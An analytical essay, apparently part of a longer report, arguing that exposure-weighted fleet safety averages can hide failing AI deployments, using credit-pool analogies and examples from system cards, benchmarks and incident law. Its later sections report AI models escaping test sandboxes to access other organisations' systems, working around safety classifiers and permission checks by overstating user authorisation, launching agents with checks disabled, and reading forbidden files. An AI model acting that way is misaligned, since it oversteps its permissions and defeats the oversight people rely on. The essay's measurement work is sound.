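The average also moves very little when a single deployment gets worse. Suppose all 200 deployments score 99.4% and one of them drops to 90%. One in ten of its interactions is now unsafe, up from about one in 170. The deployment has 0.5% of the exposure, so the average falls by 0.005 × 9.4, or 0.047 percentage points, to 99.353%. A developer that publishes one decimal place would still report 99.4%. If a second deployment dropped to 90%, the published figure would become 99.3%, which few readers would take as a warning.

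### A small share of exposure can be most of the fleet

Everything in the table is a share of exposure, not a share of deployments, and the two can be far apart. Imagine a developer with 1,000 deployments. Ten of them handle 99% of the traffic and score 99%. The other 990 share the remaining 1% and score zero:

0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 0% = 98.01%

The fleet average is still 98%, even though 99% of the deployments fail completely. This is within the limit, because an average of 98% allows up to 2% of exposure to score zero, and the failed deployments account for only 1%. Scores of zero are unrealistic, but a fleet could realistically have a few very large customers and many small ones, and the small ones could do badly with hardly any effect on the average.

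The unweighted mean for the same fleet is 0.99%. The derivation also works with each deployment counted once, so an unweighted mean limits the number of deployments just as a weighted mean limits exposure. In the invented fleet of three, the unweighted mean is 96.27%, so at most 3.73 ÷ 10, or 37%, of the deployments can score 90% or less. That is 1.12 of the three, so at most one deployment can score that low. The weighted average of 99.11% limits deployments scoring 90% or less to 8.9% of exposure, and the homework helper's actual share is 5%.

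Publishing both averages would therefore give readers an upper limit on each quantity, and it would take almost no extra work. It would not show which deployments are failing, or whether any are. A fleet that averages 98% may have no deployment below 98%.

### The average can rise while every deployment gets worse

The fleet average is weighted by exposure, so a shift in traffic can change it even when no deployment's safety changes. Suppose the bank's help desk doubles its traffic to 140,000 interactions next month and nothing else changes. The fleet now has 170,000 interactions, of which 280 + 250 + 500 = 1,030 are unsafe, and the fleet average rises from 99.11% to 99.39%. Yet there are 140 more unsafe interactions than before, and one in ten interactions with pupils is still unsafe.

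The bank's growth could even cover a decline everywhere. Suppose all three scores also fall:

| Deployment | Score, first month | Score, second month | Interactions, first month | Interactions, second month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 99.8% | 99.7% | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Refill assistant | 99.0% | 98.8% | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Homework helper | 90.0% | 88.0% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Fleet | 99.11% | 99.22% | 100,000 | 170,000 |

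Statisticians know this reversal as Simpson's paradox. A developer can check for it by applying the first month's shares of exposure to the second month's scores:

0.70 × 99.7 + 0.25 × 98.8 + 0.05 × 88.0 = 98.89

If traffic shares had stayed constant, the average would have fallen by 0.22 points. The shift in traffic towards the bank added 0.33, so the published figure rose by 0.11. Readers who see only that figure would think safety had improved that month.

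Sometimes a change of mix is good news. Sandler (2017) reports on a $500 million pool of car loans from the lender OneMain, whose borrowers had an average FICO score of 642. (FICO scores rate credit records, and a higher score means a safer borrower.) The average was 32 points higher than in OneMain's previous pool, from earlier the same year, mainly because loans to borrowers with scores of 549 or lower had dropped from 16.2% of the pool to 2.7%. An investor in the new pool had fewer weak loans, though the rise did not mean that any borrower had become more reliable, since the two pools contained different loans. Similarly, if the developer shut down the homework helper, its fleet average would rise from 99.11% to 99.59% and pupils would no longer be exposed to it.

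The record before the 2008 financial crisis is less reassuring. *Mortgage Rates and Credit Risk* (Antinolfi, Brunetti and Im, 2022) used data on more than 100 million US home loans. In pools of subprime mortgages (to borrowers with weak credit records) and Alt-A mortgages (a grade between subprime and prime), the average FICO score rose from 600 in 2000 to 680 before the crisis. Over roughly the same period, these pools had the largest loans relative to house values of any group in the data. The paper also cites Demyanyk and Van Hemert, who found that loan quality fell steadily in the six years before the crisis.

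Part of the rise in scores could reflect a larger share of Alt-A loans. Whatever the cause, a higher average score did not mean safer lending, because a loan's risk also depends on its size relative to the house's value and on the borrower's income. Similarly, if a deployment starts handling more dangerous tasks while its share of safe interactions stays the same, its safety score won't reflect the added risk.

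### Strong loans that offset weak ones

Credit analysts use the term "bar-belling" for balancing very strong loans against very weak ones in a pool. PERE Credit's *Credit ‘bar-belling’ continues with new $771 million CMBS conduit* describes it as the use of a safer loan to compensate for an increase in riskier ones.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues measured risk mainly with the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the property. A higher ratio means more risk. KBRA's own valuations are on average 35% below those of outside appraisers, so a KBRA ratio of 120% corresponds to roughly 78% on an appraiser's figures, and the borrower does not necessarily owe more than the building would sell for. In 2015, loans above 120% made up 6.1% of lending and investment-grade loans made up 4.1%. Together, these two extremes accounted for 10.2% of lending, almost double their share in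 2014.

One pool in the article, which CRE Finance World (2015) published, had an average loan-to-value ratio of 96%. Without its investment-grade loans, the average would have been 106%. Such loans typically had ratios of about 57%, and at that level they would need to be about a fifth of the pool to make this much difference:

0.20 × 57 + 0.80 × 106 = 96.2

That is close to the largest share of investment-grade loans in any of the pools, 20.4%. Across all the 2015 pools, the effect was only about three percentage points.

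These figures show that strong loans made some averages look better, but not that anyone added them for that purpose. Fitzsimmons and colleagues attribute the growth in risky loans to borrowers wanting to borrow more and lenders competing for their business on thin profit margins. Adding strong loans is also common. Moody's has a separate term, "fusion", for pools that often include a few low-leverage loans, usually on better buildings.

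According to CRE Finance World, holders of the safest bonds may prefer a bar-belled pool, because the strong loans are likely to repay on time, while holders of the riskier bonds bear more of the losses on the weak loans. People who use an AI system can't choose between safer and riskier positions in this way, since a pupil depends on the homework helper however well the bank's assistant performs.

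A developer that had to meet an average target could do the same with deployments, though the ceiling at 100% makes it harder. Coverage ratios have no such ceiling, so with a target of 1.35, one loan at 5.4 offsets nine equally large loans at 0.9. If the safety target is 98%, a deployment at 90% is 8 points below it and a perfect deployment is only 2 points above, so offsetting the homework helper's 5,000 interactions at 90% would take four times as many, or 20,000, at 100%. But traffic can be easy to add, and a busy assistant that only reports shop opening hours might supply 20,000 safe interactions in a day.

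Two pools with the same average can also differ in total risk. Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's Tackles FICO Averages* gives an example from Henry Engelken, an analyst at Moody's. In one pool, all six borrowers have a FICO score of 700. In the other, two have 600, two have 700 and two have 800, so the average is also 700. Moody's expected 1.59% of loans at 700 to fall at least 90 days behind, and 7.69% of loans at 600. It expected 3.14% for the mixed pool, nearly twice the rate of the uniform pool. These figures imply a rate of about 0.14% at 800, so moving a borrower from 700 to 800 removes about 1.5 percentage points of risk, while moving one from 700 to 600 adds about 6.

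Safety scores do not have this problem when we count unsafe interactions. A one-point fall means one more unsafe interaction per hundred, whether the deployment started at 99% or 60%. Two fleets with the same traffic and weighted average therefore have the same number of unsafe interactions and can differ only in how those interactions are distributed. The problem returns if harm grows faster than the number of failures, for instance because one user repeatedly receives dangerous advice.

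When a pool contains distinct groups, analysts can model them separately. Fender and Kiff (2004) explain in *CDO rating methodology* how Moody's rated funds similar to the corporate loan funds described earlier. Its standard method replaced the real pool with a smaller set of identical, independent loans with the same chance of default. If the pool consisted of unrelated groups with "markedly different average properties", Moody's could use a modified method. The developer with ten large deployments and 990 small ones could likewise report an average for each group, 99% and zero, which would make the failure obvious.

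Fitzsimmons and colleagues recommend calculating averages with and without the strongest loans, and looking at the median, or middle value. A few very strong loans affect the median less than the mean, but for a fleet the median can hide more failure. If the median safety score is 99.9%, almost half the deployments could still score zero, whereas with an unweighted mean of 99.9%, at most one in 1,000 could. Fitzsimmons and colleagues consider it more important to examine the highly leveraged loans individually, and KBRA publishes a spreadsheet with the figures for every loan so that investors can do this.

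## What developers publish and where deployments have failed

When Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document about how the company tested the model and what it found. The cards contain many safety scores, and the main ones are averages over a fixed set of test prompts, with the model in one or two configurations. A hospital administrator can't use these scores to learn how the model behaves for each customer.

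### What the scores average over

In September, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It announced an upgrade in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For the broadest safety test on the September card, Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic reports the harmless response rate, the share of those requests where the model's answer did not help with the harm.

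Every request in that test is harmful, whereas most requests to a real deployment are not, so the rate is not a safety score in the sense used here. Suppose the model has a harmless response rate of 94.67% and never gives an unsafe answer to an ordinary request. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the deployment's safety score is about 99.995%. If one in ten is harmful, the score is 99.47%, which would put the deployment just below the watch line in the invented fleet. The same test result can therefore correspond to different safety scores for different customers, depending on who uses the system.

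Anthropic gives the rate for two configurations. One is the model on the API (the interface that customers' software uses to reach it) with no system prompt. The other is claude.ai with Anthropic's system prompt. Both exclude some of the safeguards Anthropic applies in production, such as real-time monitoring.

| Model | Harmless responses, API without a system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests, API | The same, claude.ai |
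|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 53 | 5 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 37 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 33 | 8 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 31 | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered there | 29 | Not offered there |

Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about eleven times as often on the API as on claude.ai. Its rate was the worst of the five models on the API but within a hundredth of a point of the best on claude.ai. A customer who chose a model by its claude.ai score and then ran it without safety instructions could end up with the one that gives harmful answers most often.

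The API figures probably overstate the harm. Anthropic graded strictly to see more kinds of failure, and many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use. In one case the model refused to name a dose for an injection and then explained in detail how to inject more safely.

A model can also have a high average over 16 policy areas and still do badly in one. If each area had the same number of prompts, a score of 94.67% would be consistent with 15 perfect areas and one in which the model gave harmful answers to 85% of requests (16 × 5.33). Anthropic does attribute most of the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to one area, illegal substances. If the areas were equally large, Fable 5.1 would have to score at least 13 points lower than Opus 5 in that area, because a sixteenth of the prompts would account for more than half of the gap.

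Gains and losses can also cancel out, as they did in Reynolds's set of 100 questions, where half the scores rose and half fell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's overall performance on the standard safety tests as broadly comparable to Opus 5's. In long conversations, however, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns. When Anthropic tested it without production safeguards as an agent that writes code or operates a computer, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

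In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, its policy experts describe a user with a harmful aim, another Claude model plays that user, and graders decide whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own grading rules. Anthropic does not offer a single average for these tests and warns readers not to compare scores between areas. A developer that wants to average scores across its deployments has the same difficulty if the bank's reviewers and the tutoring company's reviewers apply different rules.

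Some published figures come from real use. Anthropic monitors Mythos 5.1's work inside the company and found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Because that figure pools all monitored outputs, it doesn't show whether the cases were spread across the company or all came from one team.

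*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card for those earlier models, comes closer to giving a count of affected deployments. It reports that a safeguard that could affect answers about machine learning was triggered in 0.03% of queries and in 0.1% of organisations. If 10,000 organisations sent 100 queries each, the safeguard would be triggered in 300 of the million queries. All 300 would come from ten organisations, which would see it in 30% of their queries. If those ten each sent ten times as many queries as the average, the share would be about 3%, still 100 times the overall rate.

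These two rates measure how often a safeguard triggers, which is not necessarily a failure, but the same rates for unsafe answers would be a useful start on tail figures. The commentary also raises the concern that, because customers can't find out which group they are in, far more than 0.1% of organisations will suspect the safeguard whenever an answer looks odd. It notes that many people on Twitter insisted that the true rate must be higher.

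OpenAI divides its results by subject, type of test and type of user rather than by customer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on challenging prompts, users under 18, attempts to trick the model past its safeguards, and simulated users with mental health problems. Another section covers factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, which are likely to go worse than ordinary ones. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has long sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. The closest either card comes to reporting on a single deployment is a section of the Astra card that forecasts misbehaviour using traffic from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool.

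### One model in several configurations

The difference between the API and claude.ai matters most when a developer fixes a fault in only one of them. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and that it had room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and said it was working on them in training for future models. Until those models are released, people who use Mythos 5 through an API customer's product may still encounter the original problems, because API customers write their own system prompts.

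Child safety was still uneven in September. In long conversations with simulated users, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of cases (±6 points) on the API and 100% on claude.ai. In some of the API conversations, the model accepted the user's claim of an academic or protective purpose and gave specific information about grooming tactics. Anthropic argues that literature on protecting children contains the same level of detail and that the information would not meaningfully help an abuser. It still encourages API customers to add their own safety instructions.

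If 19 of 20 equally busy deployments had such instructions and scored 100%, and the last had none and scored 84%, the fleet average would still be 99.2%. Real deployments would score higher, because most users are not trying to get harmful material and Anthropic applies more safeguards in production. Anthropic also requires businesses that serve minors to take extra measures. The gap between the two configurations is more informative than either score.

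Good instructions lead to some unnecessary refusals, though few here. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of requests that touched on sensitive subjects but were fine to answer, and it refused none of them on the API without a system prompt.

An outside test of OpenAI's newest model found a much larger gap between configurations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse and also runs separate classifiers that check for dangerous biological content. With the classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, had not behaved this way in the same kind of test.

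After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so SecureBio found no sign that a customer with those safeguards was ever at risk. But someone who tested only the production version would have recorded a perfect score on this task both before and after the repair. Similarly, if an owner pays a building's shortfall from other funds, the loan stays current even though the coverage ratio is below 1.0. Finding the weakness in either case requires a separate measurement.

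### How public benchmarks score safety

Developers also use public benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that anyone can run. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 of them. For 166 (79%), the main or only result is the proportion of answers in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, so the other 174 score a mild insult and instructions for a weapon as equal failures if both are in the test.

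A severity scale isn't necessarily much better. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks justify their severity levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or AI use policies. The rest rely on their creators' judgement or on labels generated by a language model, or give no reason. Few benchmarks make clear whether a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 is twice as bad as a 2 or a thousand times as bad. Trauma doctors have an established scale for grading injuries, and security engineers have one for software flaws.

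To show how severity could be included, the review estimates what failures might cost a medium-sized platform. It multiplies a benchmark failure rate by how often the relevant requests occur in real use, then applies a distribution of losses. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year under typical assumptions. This estimate is rough, but a company can compare it with its other risks, which it can't do with a pass rate.

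The benchmarks also leave out most of what would differ between deployments. Of these benchmarks, 170 test only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance. Just five cover problems that researchers in other areas have documented well but that rarely appear in safety tests, such as a model performing worse on data unlike its training data, or harms that fall unevenly on vulnerable groups. A new customer with unusual users could run into both. Only 72 benchmarks, about a third, list the risks they do not cover.

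The 79% is itself unweighted, so a benchmark that every laboratory uses counts the same as one that nobody uses. It describes the tests researchers have written, and the proportion among the tests developers rely on could be higher or lower.

### A clinical test under six conditions

Whether an average misleads in practice depends on how unevenly failures are spread. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in radiology by giving 34 language models 200 multiple-choice questions, each under six conditions, for a total of 40,800 answers. The models, all run locally, came from seven families and ranged from very small to very large.

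A radiologist labelled every answer option in advance, and a second radiologist labelled them again as a check, without seeing the first labels. A wrong answer counts as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. It counts as dangerously overconfident if it is clinically risky and the model also answers quite consistently when asked the same question repeatedly.

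The six conditions varied the information given to a model. In the simplest, the model saw only the question and the options. In another, it also received a clinician's short explanation supporting the correct answer. A third added one distracting sentence to that explanation. Two more used material from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, which the system either retrieved in a single step or assembled into a report over several steps. The last filled the model's input with as much retrieved text as would fit.

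| Condition | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Single-step retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

Filling the input with text barely changed accuracy, which was 74.0%, but raised the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds.

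Multi-step retrieval produced more correct answers than single-step retrieval but also more high-risk errors. About 40% of wrong answers were high-risk with single-step retrieval and 47% with multi-step. A hospital that chose between the two by accuracy would have chosen the one that made more high-risk errors. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but increased high-risk errors by about a third.

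The condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors between the tests, and the model's family explained 8%. The choice of model may still matter, because the remaining variation, nearly half of the total, includes differences between large and small models of the same family. Two of the conditions also depend on an explanation written by someone who knew the correct answer, which no hospital could supply for a new patient. Without those two, the conditions would differ much less.

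High-risk errors were heavily concentrated in a few questions. When the models saw only the question, the 15 worst questions had high-risk error rates between 52.9% and 97.1%, so between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error on each. The average rate of 12.0% over 200 questions is 24 high-risk errors per model. The 15 worst questions account for between 8.4 and 14.1 of these, so 7.5% of the questions produced between 35% and 59% of the high-risk errors. Chance can't explain this, because if all the questions had been equally risky, even one question with a high-risk error rate of 35% would have been unusual.

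The dangerous errors are concentrated in certain questions rather than certain customers, since nobody deployed these models in different hospitals. But the pattern suggests one way a deployment could fail. If a specialist clinic sees many cases like those 15 questions, its assistant would make far more dangerous errors than the same model with the same instructions in a general practice. Wind and colleagues limit their findings to written multiple-choice questions in radiology, while real clinical work involves images and free text.

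Such failures are also hard to notice from inside a deployment, for two reasons. Without added information, the models were almost as consistent when they made a high-risk error (87.8% on average) as when they were right (94.9%), so an operator could not rely on inconsistency as a warning. The researchers also took majority votes among groups of three models. When the models saw only the question, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. A customer who adds a second and third model as a check will therefore miss some errors that the models share, just as a mortgage pool can suffer when many property owners lose tenants in the same recession.

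### Real failures in one kind of setting

The failures described so far happened in tests designed to find them, apart from the rare cases that Anthropic's monitoring caught inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which models had caused real trouble for outside organisations, all in one unusual setting. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had then gained access to live systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

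Anthropic responded by beginning a large review of transcripts from its earlier cybersecurity tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, the company found three incidents. In each, a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, another company's test environment. The model then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of a different organisation each time.

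No overall average would have revealed these incidents. If the review had covered a million transcripts, 99.9997% would have been free of them. Anthropic already had the evidence in its transcripts. It found the incidents by looking separately at one kind of setting, which it did because another developer had just reported a problem there.

These few cases had a disproportionate effect on Anthropic's own assessment of risk. In its September card, Anthropic raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, and attributes its greater uncertainty to the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also reports a further case from outside testing, which it considers minor, in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach.

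In cybersecurity tests, unlike typical deployments, testers give the model tools for attacking computers and ask it to use them. A model that goes too far in these tests may still behave well as a pharmacy's refill assistant. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often an ordinary customer's deployment fails, though they are good evidence that rare and serious failures can cluster in one setting.

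### What the law requires developers to report

Laws requiring AI incident reports could fill some of these gaps. Wei and Heim (2026) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specifically for general-purpose AI.

- In China, a regulation from August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, and to tell the government about illegal content.
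- Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. This duty had not yet taken effect in November 2025.
- California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state. It also creates a hotline for the public.

Separate rules apply in some industries. Operators of autonomous vehicles in the United States, for instance, already have to report incidents.

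An event triggers each of these reports. None of the duties Wei and Heim describe requires a developer to publish a score for every deployment or to say how many deployments fall below a threshold. Anthropic uses categories of risk to organize its compliance framework for the California law and the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models.

Wei and Heim distinguish an incident, an event that caused harm or could have, from an issue, a flaw that may lead to an incident in the wrong circumstances. A deployment with a low safety score has an issue. The law requires a report only if the issue causes a serious enough incident. The equivalent for a loan would be telling investors about a default but not about a coverage ratio of 0.8.

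Reports of near misses, in which harm could have occurred but did not, would give earlier warning. They still would not include the number of interactions, so readers could not calculate incident rates from the reports alone. If two deployments each report five incidents in a year, but one handled a million interactions and the other 10,000, the smaller one has an incident rate 100 times as high.

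A deployment with no reports is even harder to interpret, because it may be safe or its users may have nowhere to complain. Commercial mortgage servicers put a loan on a watchlist when its borrower stops sending accounts. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers have no way for users to report harm, and that the existing forms do not always capture what happened. Independent databases collect cases from the public, but these often lack the details an investigator would need. Most of the main contributors to the best-known database are civil society groups, not the companies that run the systems.

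The developer may not have the information either. Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, which many people handle and which can injure both the farm workers who apply them and people further down the supply chain. In the United States, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies each hold part of the evidence about these injuries. When a tutoring company builds a homework helper on a developer's model, the pupils, their teachers, the company and the developer may each know about different failures.

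The people who know most about an incident may have reasons not to report it, such as a fine for each incident their company reports. Wei and Heim therefore advise against relying on a single system both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, and point to aviation as a model. NASA runs the US aviation regulator's voluntary reporting system. It does not regulate airlines, and it can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. A customer of an AI developer is in a similar position to an airline if it could lose access to the model by reporting honestly on its own failing deployment.

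## Choosing the deployment, the weight and the failing line

None of the reporting laws specifies what counts as a deployment, so a developer that wants to publish tail figures has to decide for itself. It also has to decide how much weight to give each deployment and which scores count as failures. Two developers with identical logs could choose differently, and one might report no failures while the other reports dozens.

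### What to count as one deployment

Suppose a customer runs 40 assistants with equal traffic. Of these, 36 score 99.5% and four score 90%, and the failing line is 97%. If the developer counts the customer as one deployment, its score is:

(36 × 99.5 + 4 × 90) ÷ 40 = 98.55

The customer passes, but four assistants fail if the developer counts each one separately. Counting by customer could hide more failures, because ten of the 40 assistants could score 90% and the customer would still pass with 97.1%.

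Now suppose that all 40 assistants use the same model, and that each of the four weak ones runs at five branches while the others run at one branch each. If every branch has the same score as its assistant, there are four possible results:

| Unit | Units counted | Units below 97% | Share of units below 97% | Share of traffic below 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Customer | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
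| Assistant | 40 | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Branch | 56 | 20 | 36% | 10% |

Counting by branch gives a total of 20 for four faults, much as Computershare counted one hotel mortgage six times in its table. The share of traffic is 10% either way, which is one reason to publish it beside the count.

The model version is the easiest unit for a developer to use, because developers already test each version before release. It is also the right unit for finding a fault that an upgrade introduced in every deployment. But it is a poor guide to how a particular customer's assistant behaves. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, the conditions of use explained 43% of the variation in accuracy, and the model's family explained 9%. For dangerously overconfident answers, the figures were 38% and 17%.

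A small change in setup can greatly change how often a model acts unsafely. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios with a record of earlier harmful steps. Four leading models never chose an unsafe action under a neutral system prompt, but when one sentence was added to the prompt, they chose one between 91% and 98% of the time. The scenarios were built to provoke unsafe choices, and a smaller model's rate rose by only 14 points. Still, a report that groups results by model version would put both setups in the same row.

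A safety score also depends on how requests reach the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, entirely because filters on the providers' APIs blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores would not apply to a customer whose requests bypass the filters.

For most fleets, the application is the best unit to count. It fits the definition of a deployment as one system with its own instructions, tools and users, and whoever maintains the application can usually fix a fault throughout it at once. Counting by customer is convenient because the developer already has a contract and a contact person for each one. Counting by site makes sense when users differ between sites, as they would if the same assistant served a specialist clinic and a general practice.

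Developers can't always tell where one application ends and another begins. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the company can't reliably group API requests into sessions, so it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls (actions such as running code or sending a message). It also left out groups of actions with too few calls or customers, which could remove the small, unusual deployments that tail figures are meant to capture. A developer could tell applications apart by asking customers to use a separate access key for each one.

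A developer can check its choice of unit by splitting each deployment into smaller parts and comparing their scores. The unit is too large if the parts differ by more than chance would explain, and too small if one repair would fix a dozen "failing deployments".

### How much each deployment counts

US crash reports for automated vehicles, like AI incident reports, don't include how much the systems were used, so readers can't calculate a rate from them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that dividing by miles helps only if the miles are comparable. Quiet suburban roads, for example, have fewer hazards than a city centre.

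The weight in a fleet average likewise determines what the average measures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. It suggests writing out in full the question to be answered: who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The question "Among patients whose doses the assistant checked, how many received a dangerous recommendation this quarter?" needs a different weight from "Among all conversations, how many were unsafe?"

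Suppose a fleet consists of a shopping assistant, a coding agent and a hospital's medication assistant, which together handle a million interactions a month. The medication assistant handles 2,000 of them, and 300 of its answers are unsafe.

| | Shopping assistant | Coding agent | Medication assistant | Fleet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 99.8% | 99.5% | 85.0% | Depends on the weight |
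| Share of interactions | 95% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 99.76% |
| Share of users | 98.5% | 1.45% | 0.05% | 99.79% |
| Share of hours of autonomous action | 1% | 98% | 1% | 99.36% |
| Share of people who could be seriously hurt | 10% | 10% | 80% | 87.93% |

Weighted by interactions, the medication assistant almost disappears. If every one of its answers were unsafe, the fleet average would still be 99.59%.

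Interactions are easy to count and are the natural weight for measuring how often the system goes wrong overall. Users are a better weight when a few heavy users generate most of the traffic, but in the hospital the users are nurses, and the patients, who are the people at risk, don't use the system themselves.

Hours of autonomous action suit agents, which may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a formula for this. If each step has a probability h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is:

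1 − (1 − h)^T

With h at 0.1%, the risk is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. The paper describes the increase as faster than proportional, but under its formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the risk. A weight that counts each run as one interaction would miss this difference. In early 2026, the typical turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, over 60 times as long.

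Anthropic acknowledges that time is an imperfect measure, because a faster model does the same work in fewer hours. Counting actions gives more weight to deployments that work in many small steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, partly because programming involves many repeated edits.

The number of people who could be hurt is closest to what the hospital administrator cares about, but it is the hardest to establish. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* uses the term "blast radius" for the records, accounts, systems or money that an agent's actions could reach. It argues for including permissions the agent has never used, such as permission to delete a database, just as bank regulators count part of a customer's undrawn credit as exposure.

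Any such estimate involves judgement, so a developer could choose the one that makes its fleet look best. Publishing the average weighted by interactions as well would limit this, because readers could see how far apart the two figures are. A large gap, like the one between 99.76% and 87.93%, usually means a deployment with little traffic and a lot at stake is doing badly.

The choice of weight also affects the tail figures. In the invented fleet, one deployment in three fails, and it accounts for 0.2% of interactions. Without the count, the failure would look negligible. If the shopping assistant failed instead, the count would still be one in three, but the failing deployment would account for 95% of interactions. Readers therefore need both the count and the share of interactions. Similarly, the number of reports in an incident database doesn't show how many conversations were harmful.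 Mengesha and colleagues found 12 reports from 2025 that matched a question about chatbots and self-harm, and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because a few of the reports described large numbers of users.

### Three ways to set the failing line

A developer can derive the line from the amount of harm that people are prepared to tolerate. The medication assistant handles 24,000 interactions a year. Suppose clinicians estimate that one unsafe answer in 50 would injure a patient, because nurses catch the rest, and the hospital will accept at most one such injury a year. It can then accept 50 unsafe answers:

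1 − 50 ÷ 24,000 = 99.79%

If nurses catch fewer mistakes and one unsafe answer in ten causes an injury, the line rises to 99.96%. The calculation is only as good as that estimate, but a critic can see the estimate and challenge it, which isn't possible when a line of 98% is given without explanation.

The safety line corresponds to the fixed coverage level in credit, except that someone has to choose the safety line and defend it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that other engineers already do this by expressing acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. The target can vary with the stakes, just as servicers apply a stricter coverage threshold to hotels and healthcare properties. If no deployments fall below the line, or nearly all of them do, the developer should check whether the line is sensible.

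Another approach compares each deployment with its own score at approval. Credit servicers do this when they list a loan whose coverage has fallen below 75% of the level at underwriting. For AI deployments, the comparison works better with the unsafe rate than with the safety score, because 75% of a 99.8% safety score is about 75%, which is too low a threshold to be useful. If the bank's help desk fell from 99.8% to 99.4%, its unsafe rate would triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%, and a rule that flagged any doubling would catch the decline well before the score reached a failing line of 98%.

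This approach misses a deployment that was poor from the start, such as a homework helper that was approved at 90% and is still at 90%. It also fails if the developer resets the starting score after every update. If each of five updates raises the unsafe rate by half, none of them doubles it, but together they multiply it by 7.6, which takes a deployment from 99.8% to about 98.5%. The starting score must also come from the same kind of review as the later ones, since a result on deliberately harmful test prompts is not comparable with a score from ordinary traffic.

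The third option is to flag deployments that score unusually far below the others. This doesn't require deciding how much harm is tolerable, and it can find a broken deployment in a fleet that nobody has studied. But if 50 deployments all score between 88% and 92%, none stands out, although every one would fail a 97% line. A rule that flags the bottom 5% has a similar fault, because it flags the same number of deployments whether the fleet is excellent or terrible.

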